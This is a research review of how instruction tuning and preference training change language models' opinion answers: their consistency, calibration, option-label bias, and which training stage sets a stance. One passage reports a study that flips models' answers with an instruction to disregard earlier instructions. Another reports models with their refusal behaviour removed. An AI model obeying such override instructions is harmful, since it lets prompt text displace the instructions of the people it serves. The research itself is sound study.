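Both questions start with the same variance. Sharpening nearly eliminates it for the first question and multiplies it by almost 60 for the second. The second question's Jensen-Shannon score rises from 0.035 to 0.30, but its flip rate doesn't change because the leading answer already differed between wordings before sharpening. Tuning could therefore reduce variance in a study where changes to the questions seldom alter the leading answer, and increase inconsistency in a study where they often do. That would fit the topic-by-topic inconsistency that Moore and colleagues found in tuned models.

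The assumption about odds matters because the exponent in the preference-training formula applies to the raters' odds, not the model's own. If raters prefer "yes" by 55 to 45 under both wordings, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7.4 under each wording. Model X would then go from 55% and 45% to 90% and 86%, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 4. Preference training makes answers more consistent when the reward favours the same side however the question is worded. The disagreement grows when the reward depends on the wording, or when training makes the model more certain in general but lets the prompt determine which answer it gives.

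In one experiment, a model usually gave the same answer to a public-opinion question when the prompt was repeated, but its answers varied more when the prompt was reworded or rearranged. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* had GPT-4o play five survey respondents and asked each one the same 20 OpinionQA questions, 50 times per question. In 57% of the respondent-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical, and in 80%, more than nine in ten were. The experiment then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. This raised the entropy of each simulated respondent's answers by 0.417, where the maximum entropy for five options is 1.61. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt raised it by 0.003.

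That experiment combined reordering with rewording, but the researchers also tested paraphrases alone on open-ended survey tasks with four smaller tuned models. Entropy rose by 0.98 on average, and rose most where the original prompt had produced the least variety. They don't explain why reordering or rephrasing changes the top answer of a model that is otherwise almost deterministic. Without a base version of GPT-4o for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning made that model more sensitive to wording or only more certain of its answer to each version of the prompt.

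Tuning can also change which answer is most likely. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and calculated the probability of every possible reply, which removes sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform than the base model's in all 15 matched pairs, but the most likely number stayed the same in only three. Some base models were so close to uniform that a slight shift in probability would have changed the most likely number, but others were not. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, 0.178, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 almost none.

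Ansari's results suggest that tuning does more than amplify the answers a base model already gives most often. On an opinion question, the answer a tuned model gives consistently may not be the base model's most common answer. However, Ansari tested random numbers, not opinions, and had to use different prompts for the base and tuned models.

### More confident, but seldom more accurate

With factual questions, researchers can check whether greater certainty comes with greater knowledge. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school science, academic subjects and common sense. Normalised entropy over the options was lower in the tuned version in all nine comparisons. The drop ranged from slight (0.188 to 0.173 for Llama on school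 science) to large (0.736 to 0.268 for Mistral on common sense).

Accuracy changed much less consistently. It moved by no more than one percentage point in four of the nine comparisons, fell by 2.7 points in another, and rose in the other four. The largest gain was Mistral's on common sense, from 57.4% to 69.2%, which justified some of the model's added confidence.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse after tuning in all nine comparisons. Proskurina and colleagues measured it by sorting answers into ten bands by the probability the model gave them, then comparing the average probability in each band with the share of answers that were correct. On the academic questions, Mistral's accuracy barely changed, from 59.6% before tuning to 59.7% after, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points. This consistent decline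 was specific to option probabilities. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, tuned models gave higher figures throughout, and these were better calibrated than the base models' figures in six comparisons and worse in three.

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a model's certainty about them can't be checked against its accuracy. But if tuning can move a model from moderate to near-total certainty about a fact without making it right more often, the same certainty about immigration policy is poor evidence of a considered position.

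In written answers, the narrowing seems to be strongest at the start. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates how many plausible continuations a model has at each step. Tuning typically cuts that number by a factor of two to five, and at the beginning of a response it can fall from 12 to 1.2. A survey answer is usually a letter or a "yes" at the beginning of the response.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar contrast for whole answers. Ten responses to each of 200 questions fell into an average of 9.26 distinct groups per question for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and 3.58 for the tuned version. But the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so two base-model answers that said the same thing in different words counted as distinct.

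### Asking the same question ten times

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each four-option general-knowledge question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. In two of their matched pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was clearly more consistent at every temperature.

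| Questions answered consistently, base / tuned | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% / 79% | 25% / 62% | 11% / 50% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 63% / 78% | 28% / 57% | 11% / 44% |

A threshold of at least nine matching answers in ten magnifies modest differences in probability. A model that gives its most likely answer 70% of the time has a 15% chance of meeting the threshold, while one that gives it 90% of the time has a 74% chance.

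At a temperature of 0.3, tuning raised the share of questions that Llama answered consistently and correctly from 43% to 58%, but it also raised the share answered consistently and wrongly from 10% to 22%. As a result, the proportion of consistent answers that were correct fell from 81% to 73%. A user who trusts an answer because the model repeats it would be wrong slightly more often with the tuned model.

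Lowering the base Llama's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 took it from 11% to 53% consistent, about level with the tuned model's 50% at 1.0. Sampling at 0.3 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales, which sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the answers. The higher consistency isn't evidence that the base model holds firmer beliefs, so agreement across repetitions can't show that the tuned model does either.

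Part of the gain may also come from tuned models following the answer format better. The extended version of the paper, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), gives the prompt, which instructs the model to put the letter on the first line and an explanation after it. The researchers generally let the models write only three tokens. This setup suits a tuned model better than a base one.

Pinhanez and colleagues also compare "finetuned vs. base" models, but the fine-tuning is extra training on medical text, and two of the four "base" models were already instruction-tuned. On medical exam questions at a temperature of 0.7, medical training raised the consistency of the untuned Llama 3 8B from 39% to 89%. It lowered the consistency of the two instruction-tuned models from 70% to 60% and from 58% to 34%, so further fine-tuning evidently doesn't always concentrate answers more.

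### Narrow answers without instruction tuning

Researchers who simulate surveys often find that the simulated respondents' answers vary too little, and fine-tuning is an obvious possible cause. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found that much simpler predictors also produce too little variety. They used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave a model five demographic facts about each respondent and the respondent's answers to 28 questions, then had it predict the answers to 14 others.

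The standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real answers gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the predictions vary too little. Three tuned language models averaged 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no language model, averaged 0.72. On the question of whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country, the random forest's ratio was only 0.20, compared with 0.32 to 0.46 for the language models.

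This is probably because predicting each person's most likely answer leaves out the minority. If 60% of people with a certain profile trust the government, a predictor that maximizes accuracy will answer "trust" for all of them. Its answers are then narrow because it has limited information and gives one answer per person, whether or not it was tuned on human preferences.

Ku and colleagues also tested the three language models after removing their safety training, or at least the internal activity associated with refusing requests. Variety increased for gpt-oss 120B, from 0.85 to 0.90, but decreased for Qwen3.5 27B, from 0.84 to 0.76, and for Gemma 3 27B, from 0.67 to 0.45. If tuning simply added caution that suppressed variety, removing that caution should have increased variety in all three.

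This is weaker evidence about instruction tuning than it may seem. Blocking refusals leaves the effects of SFT and most of the effects of preference training in place, so it doesn't turn an assistant back into a base model. The study also measured how much answers varied between respondents, while the matched-pair experiments measured how much one model's answers to a single question varied. A model could answer with complete certainty as each respondent and still produce a varied population if its answers depended enough on who the respondent was. Variety in a simulated survey is therefore a poor guide to how far tuning has concentrated a model's answers.

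## Which stage of training sets an opinion, and how firmly

Comparing a released base model with its tuned version can't show which stage of training changed an opinion. Some researchers have therefore run the training themselves, changing one thing at a time and saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could set a model's stance within the first tenth of training, even with data not chosen for its opinions. How hard the model's answers then were to change depended a good deal on whether the early training examples had agreed with one another.

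### Supervised fine-tuning moves stances early

Bhatia and colleagues took four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and fine-tuned each on two popular datasets for teaching general instruction-following. One was WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, from which they used about 256,000 examples. The other was Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 tasks with responses, most of them written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

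At each checkpoint, the models answered the 550 free-form questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. For each stance, the researchers averaged the probability that GPT-4o gave it across a topic's responses. (When they repeated the labelling with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25,000 responses, the two judges agreed 93% of the time.) They then calculated two figures for each stance:

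drift magnitude = average probability of the stance at the end of a training stage − average probability at the start

drift time = training steps until the stance gets close to its highest or lowest level / all steps in the stage

"Close" here means within the 95% confidence interval of the peak or trough. A drift magnitude of 0.20 for support means supportive responses became 20 percentage points more likely. A drift time of 0.1 means that after a tenth of the training, the stance had moved practically as far as it would.

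On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral response by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, or about 540 of the run's roughly 6,000 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the change was nearly complete around the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral response by only 0.01 and that of a supportive response by 0.15.

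The stances in the two datasets explain the difference fairly well. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples resembling their test questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat, 72% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on WildChat has therefore learned, in large part, to avoid taking a position, as GPT-3.5 did. It may well give the same neutral response however the question is worded, which would raise its score on a consistency test.

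Drift magnitude compares averages over 50 questions, so it doesn't measure consistency itself. A model could change its answers to half of the questions and still end with the same average stance. The experiment does establish where the average stance comes from, at least in models of this size.

### Why ordinary preference data change less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models further on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs of responses from each. They compared three algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point and stops training it to favour the preferred response once that response is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

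They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". That description fits their UltraFeedback results on abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points depending on the algorithm. It fits the results on climate action less well, because support rose by 1 point with DPO but by 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Nearly all of that increase came from neutral responses becoming supportive, so the models didn't change sides.

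Preference training may change opinions less than SFT because it rarely rewards one stance over another. When the researchers classified the preferred and rejected responses, most pairs took much the same stance but differed in length, tone or style. If the reward doesn't depend on stance, reaching the optimum of penalised reward training doesn't require changing how often each stance appears.

To test this, they made a dataset in which the two responses did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive response was always preferred in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. The table gives the results for the small Llama model that had already been through SFT on WildChat.

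| Change in the preferred stance, in points (data preferring support / opposition) | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 / +1 | +84 / +90 | +43 / 0 |
| Immigration | 0 / +8 | +53 / +46 | +15 / +2 |
| Climate action | +5 / +4 | +44 / +57 | +24 / +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 / +14 | +30 / +81 | −1 / −1 |

Depending on the labels, DPO turned a mostly neutral model into a strong supporter or a strong opponent of abortion, so an opinion set by SFT can still change. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already has and moves it only partway towards one it lacks. This fits their example, immigration, but on the other three topics in the table the model moved further towards opposition than towards support.

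PPO barely moved the model, and they attribute this to the penalty for departing from the starting model. Weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. But PPO wasn't always so restrained. Starting from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, it raised opposition by 37 points on immigration and by 54 on progressive economic policy. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for its Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so one set is probably a mistake.)

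I'd be cautious about ranking the algorithms on this evidence. The researchers used the recommended settings for each, so DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's. This may explain some of DPO's greater effect. I'm more confident in the difference between ordinary and contrasting preference data, because DPO moved the model far more when the paired responses disagreed.

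### Training on a mixture of opinions

Ordinary training data contain conflicting opinions, usually in unequal amounts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled this mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This gave them 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with at most a high school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

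They set aside half of the questions for testing. For each remaining question, they produced 25 rewordings and paired each one with one group's majority answer. They made 11 versions of the training data, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. At 50%, different wordings of the same question could have opposite answers.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five sequences of training, all starting with SFT. One sequence ended there, and the others added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to a question (eight here), and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Every stage before the last used balanced data, except in experiments on how to remove a preference or how firmly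 a model held one.

They scored each model by counting the questions on which its top answer matched each group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If 60% of the training data reflect Democrats' answers and the agreement score is above 0.6, training has amplified the imbalance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 after SFT on such a mixture. It scored 0.75 when SFT used balanced data and only DPO used the 60% mixture. Across all the unequal mixtures except the completely one-sided ones, amplification on the party questions averaged 14 points for SFT and 18 for SFT followed by DPO. It averaged only 0.2 points when GRPO came last, after DPO.

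The scoring method inflates these figures. A model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly would have the 60% answer as its top choice on every question and score 1.0, although it had amplified nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full option probabilities. Amplification persisted but was smaller in all five sequences. It fell most for SFT alone, which makes sense because SFT on evenly mixed answers left the models undecided. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread probability and 1 means certainty, their confidence was below 0.25 after SFT on balanced data, compared with about 0.7 after SFT and DPO and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO.

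The last of these figures may also explain why GRPO amplified so little after DPO. GRPO learns from differences in reward, but a very confident model tends to give the same answer all eight times and get roughly the same reward for each. The low amplification may simply mean that the model hardly learned from the last dataset.

On questions outside the training data, the models' answers moved towards the better-represented group, but generally by less than the imbalance in the training mixture. So the models learned something more general than a list of answers, though amplification was largely confined to questions they were trained on.

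Asking the models to reason first weakened the effect. In this version, the SFT and DPO training examples included a short chain of reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote to support the assigned answer, and the models wrote their own reasoning before answering the test questions. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the proportion in the data, but their confidence in the final answer to any single question was near 1 for every mixture. The researchers measured confidence after a single chain of reasoning, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. A different chain might have led to a different answer with equal confidence, but they didn't test this.

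None of these models can be compared with its base model, because all three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions. Liu and colleagues reasonably declined to treat that as an opinion.

### What it takes to change the answer

The same researchers also tried to remove models' preferences. They began with 11 Llama models trained by SFT on the different party mixtures. These models' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT, on data in which each party supplied 40% to 60% of the answers, brought all of them back to an even split between the parties. With DPO, balanced data changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

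Models that had gone through both SFT and DPO on the same mixture were even harder to change with GRPO. For 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models, no GRPO mixture restored an even balance. So in these experiments, SFT set opinions most easily and was also the most reliable way to undo them.

They also tried to change the models' answers without retraining. One method added a sentence to the prompt that presented the other party's answer as what most people say, what researchers mostly say, or one answer that someone had given. Another, more direct method told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and output the number of the other party's option. The flip rate here is narrower than the usual one because it covers only questions on which the model had given its favoured party's answer, and counts only changes to the other party's answer.

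Liu and colleagues also altered the model itself in two ways. They fine-tuned it on 40 examples with the other party's answers and, separately, halved the parameter changes from the last stage of training. The table shows Llama's flip rates on questions the training had covered, grouped by the model's leaning after the first and second stages.

| Leaning after first stage → second stage | Endorsement of other answer | Instruction to override | 40 opposing examples | Last stage's changes halved |
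|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 21% | 58% | 27% | 7% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 9% | 39% | 29% | 13% |
| Neutral → Republican | 2% | 10% | 36% | 11% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 37% | 59% |
| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 35% | 48% |

The 21% and 58% in the top row are averages of only three models, which varied widely. An endorsement flipped 36% of answers in the model whose second stage was DPO and 3% in the one whose second stage was GRPO. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger. Across 297 checkpoints for each of the three model families, both kinds of prompt flipped more answers when the first stage had left the model neutral. Instructions to override flipped 33% to 38% of answers in those models and 5% to 17% in the rest.

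Low confidence can't fully explain these changes, although a weak cue can change a model's top answer when its confidence is low. Models that went through balanced SFT, DPO and GRPO were on average over 90% of the way to certainty, yet the Llama version still changed 30% of its answers after an endorsement and 56% after an instruction to override. Perhaps training on conflicting answers to reworded questions also made the models depend less on the question alone and more on other cues in the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

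Models whose leaning had been reversed resisted the prompts about as well as those that had leaned the same way throughout. But halving the changes made in the last stage of training brought back the earlier answer about half the time. This is expected, because the last stage had reversed the answer. Still, one model may be much easier to change with further training than another that scores the same on an opinion survey and responds just as firmly to a user's objections.

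Firmness of this kind may not be desirable. A model that keeps giving a Republican answer after being told to output a different number is stable, but it fails to follow a simple instruction.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured this drawback directly. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, for 12 runs in total. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

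At each checkpoint they measured the model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the option the model chooses when the prompt doesn't mention a viewpoint. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows both an instruction to answer from one side and an instruction to answer from the other. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which option matches a description of each side. They showed the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT, and the last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

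| Held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 = balanced, 7 = fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability (7 = fully on the requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

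The starting figures are 50% and 4.00 because one copy was trained in each direction. The default settled almost completely on the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. The results were nearly the same on work and family as on familiar topics.

Training used only multiple-choice questions, which many studies of opinion rely on because they are convenient, but the models' written answers changed too. A judge model rated those answers on a seven-point scale, and the average rose from 4.00 to 5.54 after just 48 updates. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than which letter or phrase to pick.

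The models remained much more steerable in writing than in multiple choice. When the researchers told them to take the side opposite to their training, the average rating for writing fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of the midpoint. In multiple choice, they chose the trained side almost every time, whatever the instruction. A researcher who used only multiple choice would conclude that the models could no longer represent the opposing view.

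### Can't, or won't?

A model might fail to follow an instruction to express a particular view because it can't identify which answer options fit that view, or because it can identify them but still gives the answer it was trained to give. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the first kind of failure. When a model couldn't identify the matching options for a question, it rarely followed the steering instructions for that question. Models less often identified the matching options but failed to follow the instructions.

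But the recognition test may overstate what the models had lost. A question counts only if the model gets both sides right, so a model that always picks the trained option scores zero even if it can tell the sides apart. Random guessing would score about 25%, but the trained models scored 11%, probably because they tended to give one answer to any prompt of that form. The written answers also suggest that the models could still tell the two sides apart to some extent, because otherwise they would have had trouble leaning towards the requested one.

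A replication with political survey questions further weakens the recognition explanation. Dierking and colleagues took 719 Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities, and trained models towards each group. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a decline in recognition did not cause the drop in steerability. The starting model was already poor at both tasks, so it had less ability to lose, and the training evidently taught it something about which answers go with which group.

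To restore steerability, the researchers gave the collapsed Llama models further SFT on recognition questions only, showing them which option matched each side. Steerability returned to 95%, slightly above where it had started, while 90% of default answers stayed on the trained side. That share fell in some runs, most in one that had trained the model to favour short-term over long-term considerations, where it dropped to 35%. On the political questions, the same training raised steerability to 66% and left 90% of default answers on the trained side.

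Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one could directly help with the other. Even so, the speed of the recovery suggests that the models still had most of the relevant knowledge. It also shows that a model can have a firm default opinion and still be able to argue the other side, so anyone measuring stability should test the default and that ability separately.

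### How one-sided does training have to be?

Preference training produced the same two effects, but not always together. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely however strongly training penalized departures from the starting model. Steerability stayed above 80% when the penalty weight was 2 but fell below 25% when it was 0.05, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a higher β means a weaker penalty.)

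With RLHF on Llama, the researchers also varied how far the preference labels agreed by reversing them on a quarter of the training questions in one condition and on 45% in another. With the weakest penalty, the default matched the majority's side on 92% of held-out questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75 to 25, and 70% when they were split 55 to 45.

The reward models account for most of this. When the labels were split 75/25, the reward models learned the majority's view and applied it to nearly every question. With a 55/45 split, they scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of held-out questions, averaged over the 12 runs, which is close to the 70% in the final models' answers. Optimising hard against a reward model turns its slight preferences into near-certainties, but it can't produce a consistent view that the reward model never learned.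 A tuned model may therefore give near-certain answers on opposite sides of two related questions if its reward model favoured opposite sides.

Instead of repairing a collapsed model, developers could change the objective. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty for straying from a chosen mix of viewpoints. If ordinary RLHF would express viewpoint s with probability p(s), and the target mix gives it q(s), the best solution expresses it with probability

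p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where α is the new penalty's share of the two penalty weights combined. Suppose RLHF alone would produce a 99 to 1 split between two views and the target is an even split. With equal penalties α is 0.5, and the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the minority view appears 9% of the time instead of 1%. How often each view appears changes, but the choice among responses expressing the same view does not. In two small trials, a practical version moved a model's mix of stances on one value closer to the target while a reward pushed another value to one side.

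### From small experiments to commercial models

The runs in these experiments differed only in labels or proportions, so the researchers could show that the training data caused the differences in opinion. Comparisons between released models can't show this. But the training was often far more concentrated than anything a developer would use. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,300 to 2,500 examples, all of them opinion questions. Dierking and colleagues trained on a few hundred questions about a single value, and they state that they don't mean to characterise deployed models, whose training combines many objectives.

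Some checks suggest that the results don't depend entirely on these artificial conditions. Amplification still occurred when Liu and colleagues mixed general tasks into the opinion data, and when they started from models that were already instruction-tuned. Bhatia and colleagues' SFT experiment is closer to practice because it used ordinary instruction data. They also cite a 2026 blog post on Google's Gemini as a sign that SFT matters similarly for safety behaviour. But WildChat's responses come from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from an even older model, and developers' current datasets are mostly private.

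Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions when the training data contain none. Liu and colleagues used their partisan Llama models to answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard sets covering common sense, academic knowledge and school maths. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, the small model's opinions ended up closer to those of the model that wrote its training data. Developers often train one model on another's output, so filtering political questions out of the training data might not prevent a model's opinions from changing.

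None of this research tested whether a tuned model gives steadier answers than its base model when a question is reworded, but it does suggest why tuning's effect on stability might vary by topic. If a developer's data mostly support one side of an issue, tuning should produce a firm answer that stays the same under most changes to the prompt, whereas conflicting data may lead to an answer that sounds just as certain but changes more easily. Ordinary instruction data surely contain both kinds of issue, so a study's result could depend on which ones it asked about.

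## Changing the order, labels and scale of the answer options

The clearest evidence that instruction tuning stabilizes opinions comes from experiments that change only the answer options, by reordering or relabelling them or by rewording or lengthening the scale. Tuned models' answers often change less than base models' do, but many tuned models still favour an option because of its letter or position.

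### Equivalent scales

Kandlinger and colleagues apply a standard that survey methodologists call parallel-forms reliability, under which a respondent should answer two versions of a question in the same way if the versions mean the same thing. From 1,235 subjective questions in OpinionQA, they built one test that gives each question five reworded answer scales and another that lists its options in six different orders. They ran both tests with four ways of labelling the options, on eight open-weight models from four families, in base and tuned versions.

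The base models favoured early options, and their answers depended on the labels. Their answers also sometimes reversed polarity, falling on one side of an issue with one version of the scale and on the opposite side with another. This is much worse than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", because it changes the stance a researcher would report.

Tuning cut the variance of the responses by about 50%, and the tuned models could treat scales with the same meaning as equivalent. This experiment is the most direct evidence that tuning makes survey answers steadier, because it used opinion questions and compared base and tuned versions.

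Some of the remaining variance may be reasonable, because the scales also differed in their number of options. A respondent who picks "agree" on a four-point scale might well prefer "neutral" when a middle option is available. Scoring can add variance too. If the options have evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, "agree" is worth 0.67 on a four-point scale and 0.75 on a five-point one, so the score of a model that always answers "agree" would still vary slightly. Neither effect explains why tuned models did better than base models, but they make zero variance an unrealistic target.

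When the options came in random order, the tuned models were more consistent without labels than with them. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in symbol binding, the step in which a model matches its chosen answer to the right letter or number. Shuffling a scale probably makes that step harder, because the numbers no longer follow the order of the scale. Without labels, the model can give the answer itself. Some of the inconsistency in tuned models therefore seems to come from reporting an answer rather than choosing it.

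### The pull of the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports much less encouraging results for tuning. The researchers asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option and first looked at how evenly the probabilities were spread.

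In the survey, Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The base models spread their probabilities about as evenly on the second question as on the first. The spread depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question's content, so the researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters beside the answers.

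To check, they averaged each model's choices over the possible orders of the answers and calculated

A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Across all the orders, each answer appears beside the letter A equally often. If letters and positions had no effect, A would therefore get exactly 1/k of the choices. On a four-option question, a model that chooses A 60% of the time has an A-bias of 0.35, and one that always chooses A has the maximum of 0.75.

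Every model had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest bias and tended to give the same letter whatever the question. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

After averaging, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. The tuned models' answers varied much more, from a near-even split on some questions to a clear leaning on others. Tuned models therefore responded more to the content of the question, even though their bias toward the letter A was about as strong as the base models'.

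A model that picks A whatever the order can still have a near-even average across orders. The smallest base models tended to do this, while the larger ones often spread their probability almost evenly before any averaging. Moore and colleagues left out many small models, so the larger models' even spread may partly explain why the base models in their study scored as more consistent.

In the main experiment, the first option was always labeled A, so the result could reflect label bias, order bias or both. A follow-up with base models separated the two by sometimes labeling the first option B and the second A. Both biases were statistically significant on most questions, but label bias was more common, and order bias declined more as models got larger.

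Models may be attracted to A because it so often begins an English sentence. When I, which begins sentences even more often, replaced B, the small models favoured I. With letters of more similar frequency, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common but order bias grew considerably, so neutral labels alone don't solve the problem.

People filling in a written survey tend to favour the first option, whatever its label, while the base models favoured the option labelled A even when it came later. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* notes that concurrent research on survey design also found that models' response biases generally differ from people's. Survey techniques developed for people may therefore miss the biases that matter most in models.

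The researchers also suggest that option effects could explain why human feedback seemed to move OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, although Santurkar and colleagues had still found that shift when they tried other option orders. The disagreement shows that a claim about a model's politics can depend heavily on how a study handles option order.

### How tuning can help while the bias remains

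The two results are closer than they look, because variance and A-bias are on different scales. Suppose a researcher asks a yes/no question twice, with "yes" as option A the first time and as option B the second. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes". The letter A gets p₁ the first time and 1 − p₂ the second, so

A-bias = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2 − 1/2 = (p₁ − p₂)/2

The mean of p₁ and p₂ is halfway between them, so each lies half the difference away from it. The variance is the square of that distance:

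variance = ((p₁ − p₂)/2)² = (A-bias)²

Halving the variance therefore reduces the A-bias by only 29%, for example from 0.30 to 0.21. A reduction that small could easily go undetected with 25 questions per model and models of very different sizes.

How strongly the model prefers the answer itself also matters. In the hypothetical example below, labeling an answer A always triples the odds that the model chooses it.

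| | Base model, opinion question | Tuned model, opinion question | Tuned model, census question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" with no letter effect | 55% | 95% | 50% |
| Probability when "yes" is A | 79% | 98% | 75% |
| Probability when "yes" is B | 29% | 86% | 25% |
| A-bias | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.063 |

The letter has the same effect on the odds in all three columns. On the opinion question, the tuned model prefers "yes" so strongly that the letter barely changes its answer. On the census question, the model has no preference, so the letter determines the answer. Many census questions give a language model no reason to prefer any answer, such as "What is this person's sex?" when the prompt describes nobody.

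Still, the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers got very similar results when they repeated their analysis with the OpinionQA questions and with about 2,300 questions from international attitude surveys.

The rest of the difference may come from what each study changed and how it read the answers. A model can learn that "favour" and "support" mean the same thing and still tend to choose A. Kandlinger and colleagues tested reworded scales as well as reordered ones, so their tuned models had more ways to improve. The A-bias figures also rely on next-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in tuned models these often don't match the answer the model goes on to write. Kandlinger and colleagues also found that tuned models were steadier without labels, which means that labels still affected them.

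### Formats and labels in other matched pairs

Two further studies compared base and tuned models on factual questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Neither found a general improvement.

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) varied the format of the option labels and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine out of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap in only five, which is what one would expect if tuning had no effect on label sensitivity. The models also often answered with labels the prompt had not specified.

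Measuring the gap could hide some real improvement. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% with every label format, so it has almost no gap, and the gap can grow if tuning teaches it to answer some questions correctly. Consistency scores have a similar problem with undecided models.

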